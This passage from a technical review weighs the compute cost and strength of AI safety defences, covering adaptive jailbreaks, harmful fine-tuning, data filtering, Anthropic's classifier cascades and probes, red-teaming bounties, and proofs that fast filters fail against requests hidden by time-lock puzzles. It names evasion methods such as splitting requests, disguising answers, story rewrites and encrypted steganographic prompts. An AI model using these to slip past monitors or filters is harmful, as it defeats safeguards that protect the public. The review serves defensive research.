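Farashah and colleagues didn't test TEA against CCE. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, the two methods in the previous comparison that retrain the text encoder, did well against text attacks but failed against CCE in more than half of the tests. TEA's 5 seconds of training include no search for attacks, so its resistance to text attacks is no reason to expect it to resist embedding attacks. Attacks also don't have to go through the prompt. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TINA* that models can keep visual knowledge of a concept after state-of-the-art erasure has removed its link to words.

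### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Adaptive attacks also broke most of the twelve published language-model defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). These included defences that change the weights and defences that act at inference, so neither way of using compute protected models reliably.

One objection is that such attackers put in more effort or have more access than many real ones. This is reasonable for a hosted service, whose users may have a limited number of requests and no knowledge of the defence. If a defence is judged by whether an attack takes longer than a minimum time set by the developer, one that specialists break after days of work could still be good enough against someone who gives up after an hour. The objection is weaker when attackers share results, because only one of them has to find a working prompt.

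A success rate measured at one level of attacker effort can't settle this disagreement. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, recommend a check from older work on adversarial attacks: measure success as the attacker's effort grows, and see whether doubling the effort still increases it. If it does, the reported rate depends on when the tester stopped. A developer could then see how much effort the defence adds for attackers of different strengths, which is the quantity to compare with the resources the defence uses.

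### Removing a defence from an open-weight model

Zheng and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can omit external filters and inference-time guidance. SLD, SAFREE, guard models and voting schemes such as SmoothLLM therefore slow down only the users who keep them, and giving these defences more compute does not stop an attacker who removes them.

The same probably applies to GLoCE and SPM, although both involve training or other preparation. Their added modules adjust to each request, so a developer can't simply merge them into the model's fixed weights. The modules stay separate, and a user can delete them.

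Changes to the weights are harder to remove, but only if the original weights are unavailable. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has been public since 2022, so erasing a concept from it now does not stop anyone who already has the original. These experiments are mainly useful to developers who have not yet released a model and will release only the defended version.

Even then, the choice of component matters, because attackers may be able to obtain the original version. AdvUnlearn, DES, TEA and S-GRACE all retrain the text encoder, and many image generators use a text encoder that was already public. TEA leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, so the original encoder still works with it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) discusses the same problem for the autoencoder, which converts images to and from their compressed form. The paper has to assume that attackers can't obtain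 the original version of whatever the developer changed, because putting it back would restore the undefended model without any training.

A defended text encoder can be moved from one generator to another, but a user can just as easily replace it with an undefended one. Yin and colleagues moved the encoder they had trained with S-GRACE into three related generators and lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk in each, for example from 83.1% to 23.2% in Protogen. Going by the tests above, the text encoder is the best place to train a defence against prompts, but it is among the worst if the defence has to keep working after the model's weights are released. A change to the denoising network, such as the one Zheng and colleagues propose, doesn't have this weakness if the developer keeps the original network private.

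### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

A user who can't restore the original weights can still train the model further. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences that try to make harmful fine-tuning slow or useless. Some aim to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others aim to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability.

In many of these methods, the developer simulates an attack during training and penalises the result. The loss has the form

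ordinary safety and ability loss + λ × (penalty on the model after a simulated attack)

The simulated attack may be one training step or a short series of steps. Other methods train the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights or activations. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen methods have the same weakness, because each prepares the model for a limited attacker and nothing enforces that limit after release. The developer can't solve this just by training for longer, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the finished model.

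They tested six of the methods on four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three attack settings, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. Each attack made three passes through a set of harmful examples. A judge then scored how useful the model's answers to other harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average and by at least 0.02. With the strongest setting on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the increase much.

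An attacker also needs the model to remain capable, which Zloczower and colleagues measured as accuracy on 600 general questions. In some runs it did. Llama 2, defended with a method called Vaccine, rose from 0.01 to 0.39 in harmfulness while its accuracy improved from 45% to 54%. Other attacks made the model less accurate. Qwen3 with VAA, a defence that trains for safety under changed weights, finished at 0.24 in harmfulness, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 26%.

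VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success, with harmfulness never rising above 0.07. However, the defence had reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 66% to 43% before any attack began, so it would be hard to persuade people to use that model instead of an undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one set of harmful examples, and tested none of the methods that mainly try to remove harmful information from the model's activations. A real attack could also be stronger, because they didn't adapt theirs to any defence and stopped after three passes. Earlier work they cite, by Qi and colleagues, found that even changes such as a different random seed could overturn the reported robustness of two other defences, RepNoise and TAR.

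Spending more compute on simulating a longer attack can make a defence last longer. Kang and colleagues trained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to spoil edits of pictures their owners had marked as protected, then tested how long this behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. They measured protection by how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of unprotected ones. Image fidelity, in decibels, measures how accurately the model reproduces unprotected pictures, and higher is better.

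| Training | Protection at release | Protection after 20 passes | Passes until removal | Image fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated attack | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| Short simulated attack | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| Long simulated attack | 0.743 | 0.622 | more than 20 | 25.7 dB |

The short simulation used extra compute without any benefit because it covered only the beginning of the real attack. The long simulation made the attack take more than 20 times as long but also reduced fidelity for every user of the model. A second run kept less of the protection, scoring 0.495 instead of 0.622, and the attack changed only part of what the defence had trained. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, not as security.

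### Filtering the data before training

A developer can try to avoid the problem by never teaching the model the forbidden subject. Creţu and colleagues tested this on image models, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. An image model can combine subjects that it has seen only separately, so they aimed to remove one of the two subjects by filtering pictures of children out of two training collections. They trained models from scratch with and without the filter, then asked people to judge whether the models could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

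Even after filtering, an attacker needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success. By the formula for repeated attempts, that corresponds to a success rate of at least 22% per prompt. Filtering did raise the number of prompts needed by a few, and it made the people in the pictures look at least six years older. But for the larger collection, the developer would have used the 1,728 processor-hours mentioned earlier to make an attacker send 9 prompts, which takes about a minute.

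The filter's mistakes explain part of this result. The best detector for the smaller collection found 94% of the pictures of children, which left an estimated 9,800 in the training data. In the larger collection, about 519,000 remained. The same detector removed many pictures without children, and the filtered model trained on the larger collection became worse at producing pictures of playgrounds. A more accurate filter would help, but the most accurate one found for the larger collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run without parallel processing and cost about $23,400.

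Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining benefit. After the 16 minutes of training described earlier, an attacker needed only one more prompt for the smaller collection than with an unfiltered model, and no extra prompts for the larger one.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether perfect filtering of training data would protect a model. They used a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained, so the model could not have seen it. At least 100 attempts with prompts alone all failed, which suggests a success rate below about 3%. After fine-tuning, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. Perfect filtering could therefore protect a hosted model, whose users can't retrain it, but not an open-weight one.

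Results for language models are more favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's pretraining data gave it lasting resistance to later training on such material, and required little extra compute. This fits the UNDO experiments, in which models retrained on filtered data relearned an unwanted ability slowly.

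The two findings may differ because dangerous technical knowledge is harder to put back than a character's appearance. A few pictures can teach an image model to draw a new character, and the model can already draw glasses and combine the two. Dangerous technical knowledge consists of many separate facts and methods, so an attacker needs more material and training to restore it. A filter also works better if the forbidden text is easier to recognise, or if the model can't reconstruct the content from related material that remains. No experiment has yet tested these explanations by applying the same filter and attack to both kinds of model.

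How much compute filtering adds also depends on when the developer decides to filter. A developer who decides before pretraining only has to run the filter, which can take a tiny amount of compute compared with the training run. A developer who decides after the model is finished has to train it again from scratch, and even UNDO saves only part of that compute. Developers who plan to release weights therefore have a strong reason to choose what to leave out before training begins.

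## Deployed systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published overhead figures and attack results for two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, an inference-time defence for its hosted models. The second generation uses a small fraction of the compute that the first did, and testers found serious weaknesses in it less often.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

The classifiers are guard models for a few kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that separates allowed subjects, such as high-school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers to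 fit each rule. The developer translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new data.

One classifier reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The training loss for this classifier is

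λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + sum over t of (error in predicting "harmful" from the first t tokens)

The sum rewards early detection. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic tested a practical version of the system on synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter public account, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker would need 67 independent attempts instead of 2 for a 95% chance of success. The 86% is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training.

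The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute for each request. The refusal rate for real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. This increase was not statistically significant.

Sharma and colleagues found that their system used less compute per request and stopped more attacks with trained classifiers than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as the classifier. Among trained classifiers, however, larger models and more training data improved security at the same rate of false alarms.

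### The first red-teaming results

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In one such test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

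That result comes from an earlier prototype, not the version that added 23.7% to the compute. The prototype used classifiers as large as the model they protected and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend than a system people would want to use.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

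The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while on a live service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

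### Reading the question and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general ways around the first generation of classifiers. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the request. Both work because neither classifier sees the whole conversation.

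These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a worse answer than an ordinary user would. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others could lower the score less than either did.

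Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer in light of the request. This raised the compute for the defence by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers, but testers found serious weaknesses about half as often. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count a weakness as serious if one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

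Attacks on the exchange classifier also took longer to find. Testers found four attacks that got the old system to answer all eight questions, and estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. They found only one that did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### The expected cost of a cascade

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first classifier reads everything and sends only suspicious conversations to the second. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the second stage, then

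expected cost per request = c₁ + p × c₂

The first stage can be overcautious without annoying users, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's system, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic. The expected compute per request is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on every request.

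The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software account for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3 for the cascade, so the rounded values for c₁ and p must omit something, perhaps that suspicious conversations are longer than average.

A cascade can also create a weakness. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of attacks, and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then

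share of attacks missed = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If the first stage misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 2% of those it receives, the cascade misses 6.9%. Improving the second stage cannot bring the total below 5%, because an attacker only needs to fool the first classifier, which uses less compute. In red-teaming, the cascade did about as well as the exchange classifier, and bounty participants found no universal jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

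### Why probes use so little compute

In the cascade, 0.33 of the 0.43 comes from the first stage, so a cheaper first stage offers the largest remaining saving. Anthropic therefore turned to probes, which reuse the main model's activations. As a language model reads a conversation, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A separate classifier has to process the same conversation again through its own layers. A linear probe multiplies the existing numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up:

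score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. If the probe reads all L layers of a model whose activations have d numbers per layer, it takes about 2Ld operations per token. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

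Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested this idea at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A probe detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. In a cascade, either method reduced the total compute for classification more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some of the compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The attack prompts came from people attacking other systems, so the study did not test how probes would fare against attackers who targeted them.

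Training a probe to check answers as the model writes them raises a further difficulty. The training data labels a whole conversation as harmful, but its opening may be innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the error at each position:

weight at position t = exp(score at t / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all positions

τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so training doesn't push the probe to flag innocent openings. Any confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the whole answer.

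The probe let through about 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the Haiku classifier with another separate classifier, even though that pairing uses more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier make more of their mistakes on different attacks than the two separate classifiers do, so each can catch attacks the other misses.

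### Security and cost across four versions

Anthropic's final system uses a probe as the first stage, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of both scores. With c₁ close to zero, the expected compute is about 0.055c₂, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43c₂. The table gives the figures that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for all four versions, with compute relative to the first generation.

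| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attack attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The added compute now depends almost entirely on p. If twice as many conversations looked suspicious, the final system would need twice the compute, while the earlier cascade would need only about 23% more.

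Refusals fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports. That figure is based on a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 tests. The first-generation system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for comparison refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. Refusals rose slightly between the cascade and the final system.

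The last system is probably more secure than the first, but testers found too few weaknesses to be certain. If the two were equally secure, a difference at least this large in the last one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger that reading the question and answer together, as all three later systems do, improves security. Testers found 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts against those three, and 13 in 695,000 against the first. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

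Both calculations assume that the weaknesses are independent and the tests are equivalent. The tests were not equivalent, because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed some of the questions and raised the rewards partway through. These differences are far too small to explain the saving in compute.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind found similar savings in a harder field, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to classify each request. Its weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

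| Check | Weighted error | Missed attacks in very long inputs | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13% | 34% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 2.4% | 1% | 36% |
| Redesigned probe | 2.6% | 3% | 42% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 3.5% | 88% | 43% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 99% | 48% |

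The redesigned probe was nearly as accurate as the two language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. Pro takes more compute than Flash but was no more accurate.

The simple probe failed on long inputs because it averages over every token, so a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the average. Training an attention probe, which learns which tokens to emphasise, on long inputs solved this but took 22 times as much compute. The redesigned probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It handled long inputs nearly as well after training only on short ones, so the redesign avoided most of the extra training compute.

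A cascade that sent 8% of requests from the probe to Flash had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that outperforms Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost of Flash alone. By the cost formula, sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone if all requests were equally long, so the 8% and the one-fiftieth probably describe different thresholds or requests of different lengths.

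The low weighted errors do not show how many determined attackers would get through. The redesigned probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google nevertheless used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. The probes are useful mainly because they need little enough compute to run on all traffic.

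Anthropic has since reused computation in another way, by asking Claude itself for a brief safety assessment after each answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that this takes little compute because the results of reading the conversation are still in memory. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The comparison doesn't measure the misuse that both methods missed. A 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking answers.

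### What hours of red-teaming measure

Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. Assuming a constant average rate of discovery, this result supports 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 580 hours. It doesn't show that the system is more secure than the one in the 2025 public challenge, where participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time.

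How much an hour of testing achieves also depends on who does the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, uses its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method, and more than 7 hours to break the second system's, using a new method. The second attack took about 40 times as long, but still less than one working day.

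The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It attributes the differences between systems mostly to the effort and resources companies put into developing and testing their defences, rather than to the models' capabilities. Compute overhead doesn't include most of that investment. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

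Protection is also much stronger in the fields that companies prioritise. Davies (2025), of the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The results for Constitutional Classifiers cover weapons of mass destruction, so they are not evidence of the same protection against fraud or harassment.

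Automation makes human hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. How much money an attack costs may therefore be a more useful measure than how long it takes.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated what an attacker would spend to jailbreak four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically, and calculated the cost of finding a combination that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more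 than $14,000.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for random search. According to FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the tests included 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold, so a skilled attacker might spend much less than a random search costs.

The results for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on the tester. The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's failure to find such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gives limited reassurance about attackers who use other methods.

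### When harmless requests pay for security

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that send suspicious requests to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed the classifiers and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their findings, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users from June 12 to July 1.

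Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a reported bypass as minor because several less capable models could produce the same results. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures defence against a static attack, since it covers only one known technique.

Anthropic had already widened what it calls a safety margin at launch, accepting more false alarms in order to catch more harmful requests. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. As with the strength settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, changing the threshold doesn't require a larger classifier or more computation.

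The number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of security by itself, since many may only unlock harmless material that the defences block as a safety margin. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use.

Switching to a weaker model can inconvenience users considerably. In biology, Anthropic expected many legitimate questions to go to the weaker model, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. A journalist for Understanding AI found in June 2026 that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the question later got a normal answer. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that less than 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker model. A session can contain many requests,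 so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier classifiers refused. If the true share is near 5%, far more users would notice the false alarms than would notice 1% more compute.

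## What theory says about cheap filters and costly defences

Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the compute for a request, and testers have found few serious weaknesses in them. But tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every filter or every attack of a given kind, if the model and the attacker fit its definitions.

### A message that takes too long to open

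Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models have harmful prompts that a filter can't distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. In their setting, a filter reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. The filter's developer can try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the finished filter can't see the model's weights or activations. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts; otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

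The filter has to use less compute than the model, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it. The developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to make and a long time to solve. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

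To find s, a solver starts with r and squares it t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The puzzle reveals n and r but not p or q. The proof assumes that nobody without p and q can find s much faster than by doing the squarings one after another, even with many processors. The attacker, who knows p and q, can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

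For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver has to do ten squarings. The attacker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16, the same result as the ten squarings. With primes of realistic size and t = 1 billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the attacker needs a few thousand multiplications.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with s as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes harmless prompts picks each word at random from a set of probabilities. The attacker runs the same program but uses the encrypted data, which looks random, to make the choices. Suppose the program would normally write "garden" a quarter of the time and "forest" the rest. The attacker reads two bits of the data and writes "garden" if they are 00 and "forest" otherwise. "Forest" doesn't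 reveal which of the other three pairs came up, so the method encodes the remaining information in later words. A reader who knows the method can recover every bit.

The model in the proof reverses these steps by recovering the bits from the words, solving the puzzle and decrypting the request, which it then answers. A filter that could recognise such prompts could also tell the encrypted data from random bits without solving the puzzle, which the assumption rules out. A fast filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts would therefore block only about 1% of these attacks. To do better, a filter would need roughly as much time per prompt as the model spends on the puzzle, even with extra processors.

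Ball and colleagues extend the result to other settings.

| Setting | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker hides a puzzle in the prompt | Time-lock puzzles exist | Prompt filters much faster than the model |
| The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All prompt filters that run in polynomial time |
| The model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All prompt filters that run in polynomial time |
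| The model hides a puzzle in its answer | Time-lock puzzles exist | Output filters, including some slower than the model |

"Polynomial time" here means, roughly, any amount of computation too small to break the encryption. If the model shares a key with the attacker, as a model with a backdoor might, no realistic increase in the filter's compute helps. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail if the attacker hides the request with a watermarking method that survives the filter's edits.

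The result about filtering answers applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A filter can still catch plain instructions for making a weapon. The puzzle attack hides a request in the prompt, but the model answers it openly, so a filter that reads the answer could stop the attack.

### What the result means for real filters and probes

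The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any current chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived, since it looks for puzzles hidden in the choice of words. The prompts would also be long. With a typical 2,048-bit key, n and r together take about 4,000 bits, or 2,000 words at two bits per word. The proof doesn't establish how common harmful prompts of this kind are, so it can't be used to predict an attack success rate.

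In reply, Ball and colleagues point to the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, which exploited a flaw that had once looked equally artificial. The example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't make this attack more likely.

Existing jailbreaks already exploit a weaker version of the same gap. If an attacker rewrites a request in a computer encoding, a small filter may be unable to decode it even though the model can. But a developer can easily train the filter to decode a known encoding, whereas a time-lock puzzle takes just as long to solve every time.

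The assumption that repeated squaring has no shortcut could also fail. Nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer could find the prime factors and use the attacker's own method. In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang propose puzzles based on a different kind of problem that might resist quantum computers, so the argument may not depend on squaring.

The theorem doesn't apply to probes, because they read the model's own activations. After the model in the proof decrypts the hidden request, it processes the request as if the user had sent it openly. A probe that reads the activations at that stage is as likely as usual to catch the request, and it still needs little compute because the model has already solved the puzzle. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the weights.

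This removes one objection to probes but doesn't show that they are secure. Other models might represent the decrypted request in a form that a simple probe can't read. Even without cryptography, Google's redesigned probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Correcting an answer without detecting the attack

A defender who can't recognise an attack may still be able to answer correctly. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. In both, the defender trains a model and the attacker studies it before choosing an input. Defence by detection has to flag any input that the model gets wrong, while defence by mitigation can instead work out a new answer once the input arrives. Both must avoid flagging many ordinary inputs.

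If every input has only one correct answer, as in classification, the two are equivalent. A defender who can work out the correct answer can compare it with the model's, and any difference shows that the model was wrong. In text or image generation, an input can have many correct answers, so a difference doesn't show that the model was wrong.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation can then succeed where detection is impossible. Their original version counts the training examples each side uses. The October 2026 version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, counts computation instead. It uses an artificial task built around a long calculation whose steps must run in order.

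Each input in this task contains a state of the calculation and a short proof that reaching it took ℓ steps. A correct answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that hides ℓ but still lets the model calculate with them.

If the defender spends S steps on training, the model can answer inputs up to a level of about S. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it. Each answer raises the current level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so about 2√S rounds are enough to reach an input that the model gets wrong. The attacker then encrypts this input so that it looks like any other encrypted input, and a detector can't flag it without also flagging ordinary ones.

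A defender who waits for the input can continue the calculation from the state the attacker supplied. An attacker with a compute budget proportional to S can't supply a state much beyond step S, so about √S more steps are enough. Ignoring constant factors, if S is 1 million, the defender needs about 1,000 steps per input to withstand an attacker who uses a million. At inference, the defender needs far less computation than the attacker.

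But the defender can't tell which encrypted inputs are attacks, so it has to run the extra steps on all of them. After 1,000 such inputs, the defender has used as much compute at inference as in training. A cascade wouldn't reduce this compute, because its first stage couldn't identify the attacks.

The extra work doesn't always have to happen at inference. In the original version, the defender trains on K examples, then needs only about √K fresh ones to correct the answers. Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the defender could collect those fresh examples during training and store them privately. The defence works because the attacker hasn't seen what the defender learned from them, so it doesn't matter when the defender collects them.

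Under the definition, the exchange also ends after the defender's reply. On a live service, an attacker could send the corrected answer back as the next input. In the calculation task, each round would raise the level, and the defender would gradually need more steps per request.

Gluch and Goldwasser relate their definition to OpenAI's work on using more compute at inference. The link is loose, because the defender in the proof continues a known calculation with a checkable result, while a chatbot reasoning about whether to refuse a request has no such procedure. OpenAI also found in its experiments that more reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear. The proof shows that extra compute at inference can achieve something that no amount of detection can, but it does not show that longer reasoning achieves it.

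### A limit on risk that doesn't depend on training time

The bound that Farashah and colleagues prove for TEA limits how often attacks succeed, whereas the filtering theorem limits what a defence can do. The risk, or chance of nudity, is at most d/2 higher on forbidden prompts than on harmless ones, where d is the divergence between the two groups of embeddings:

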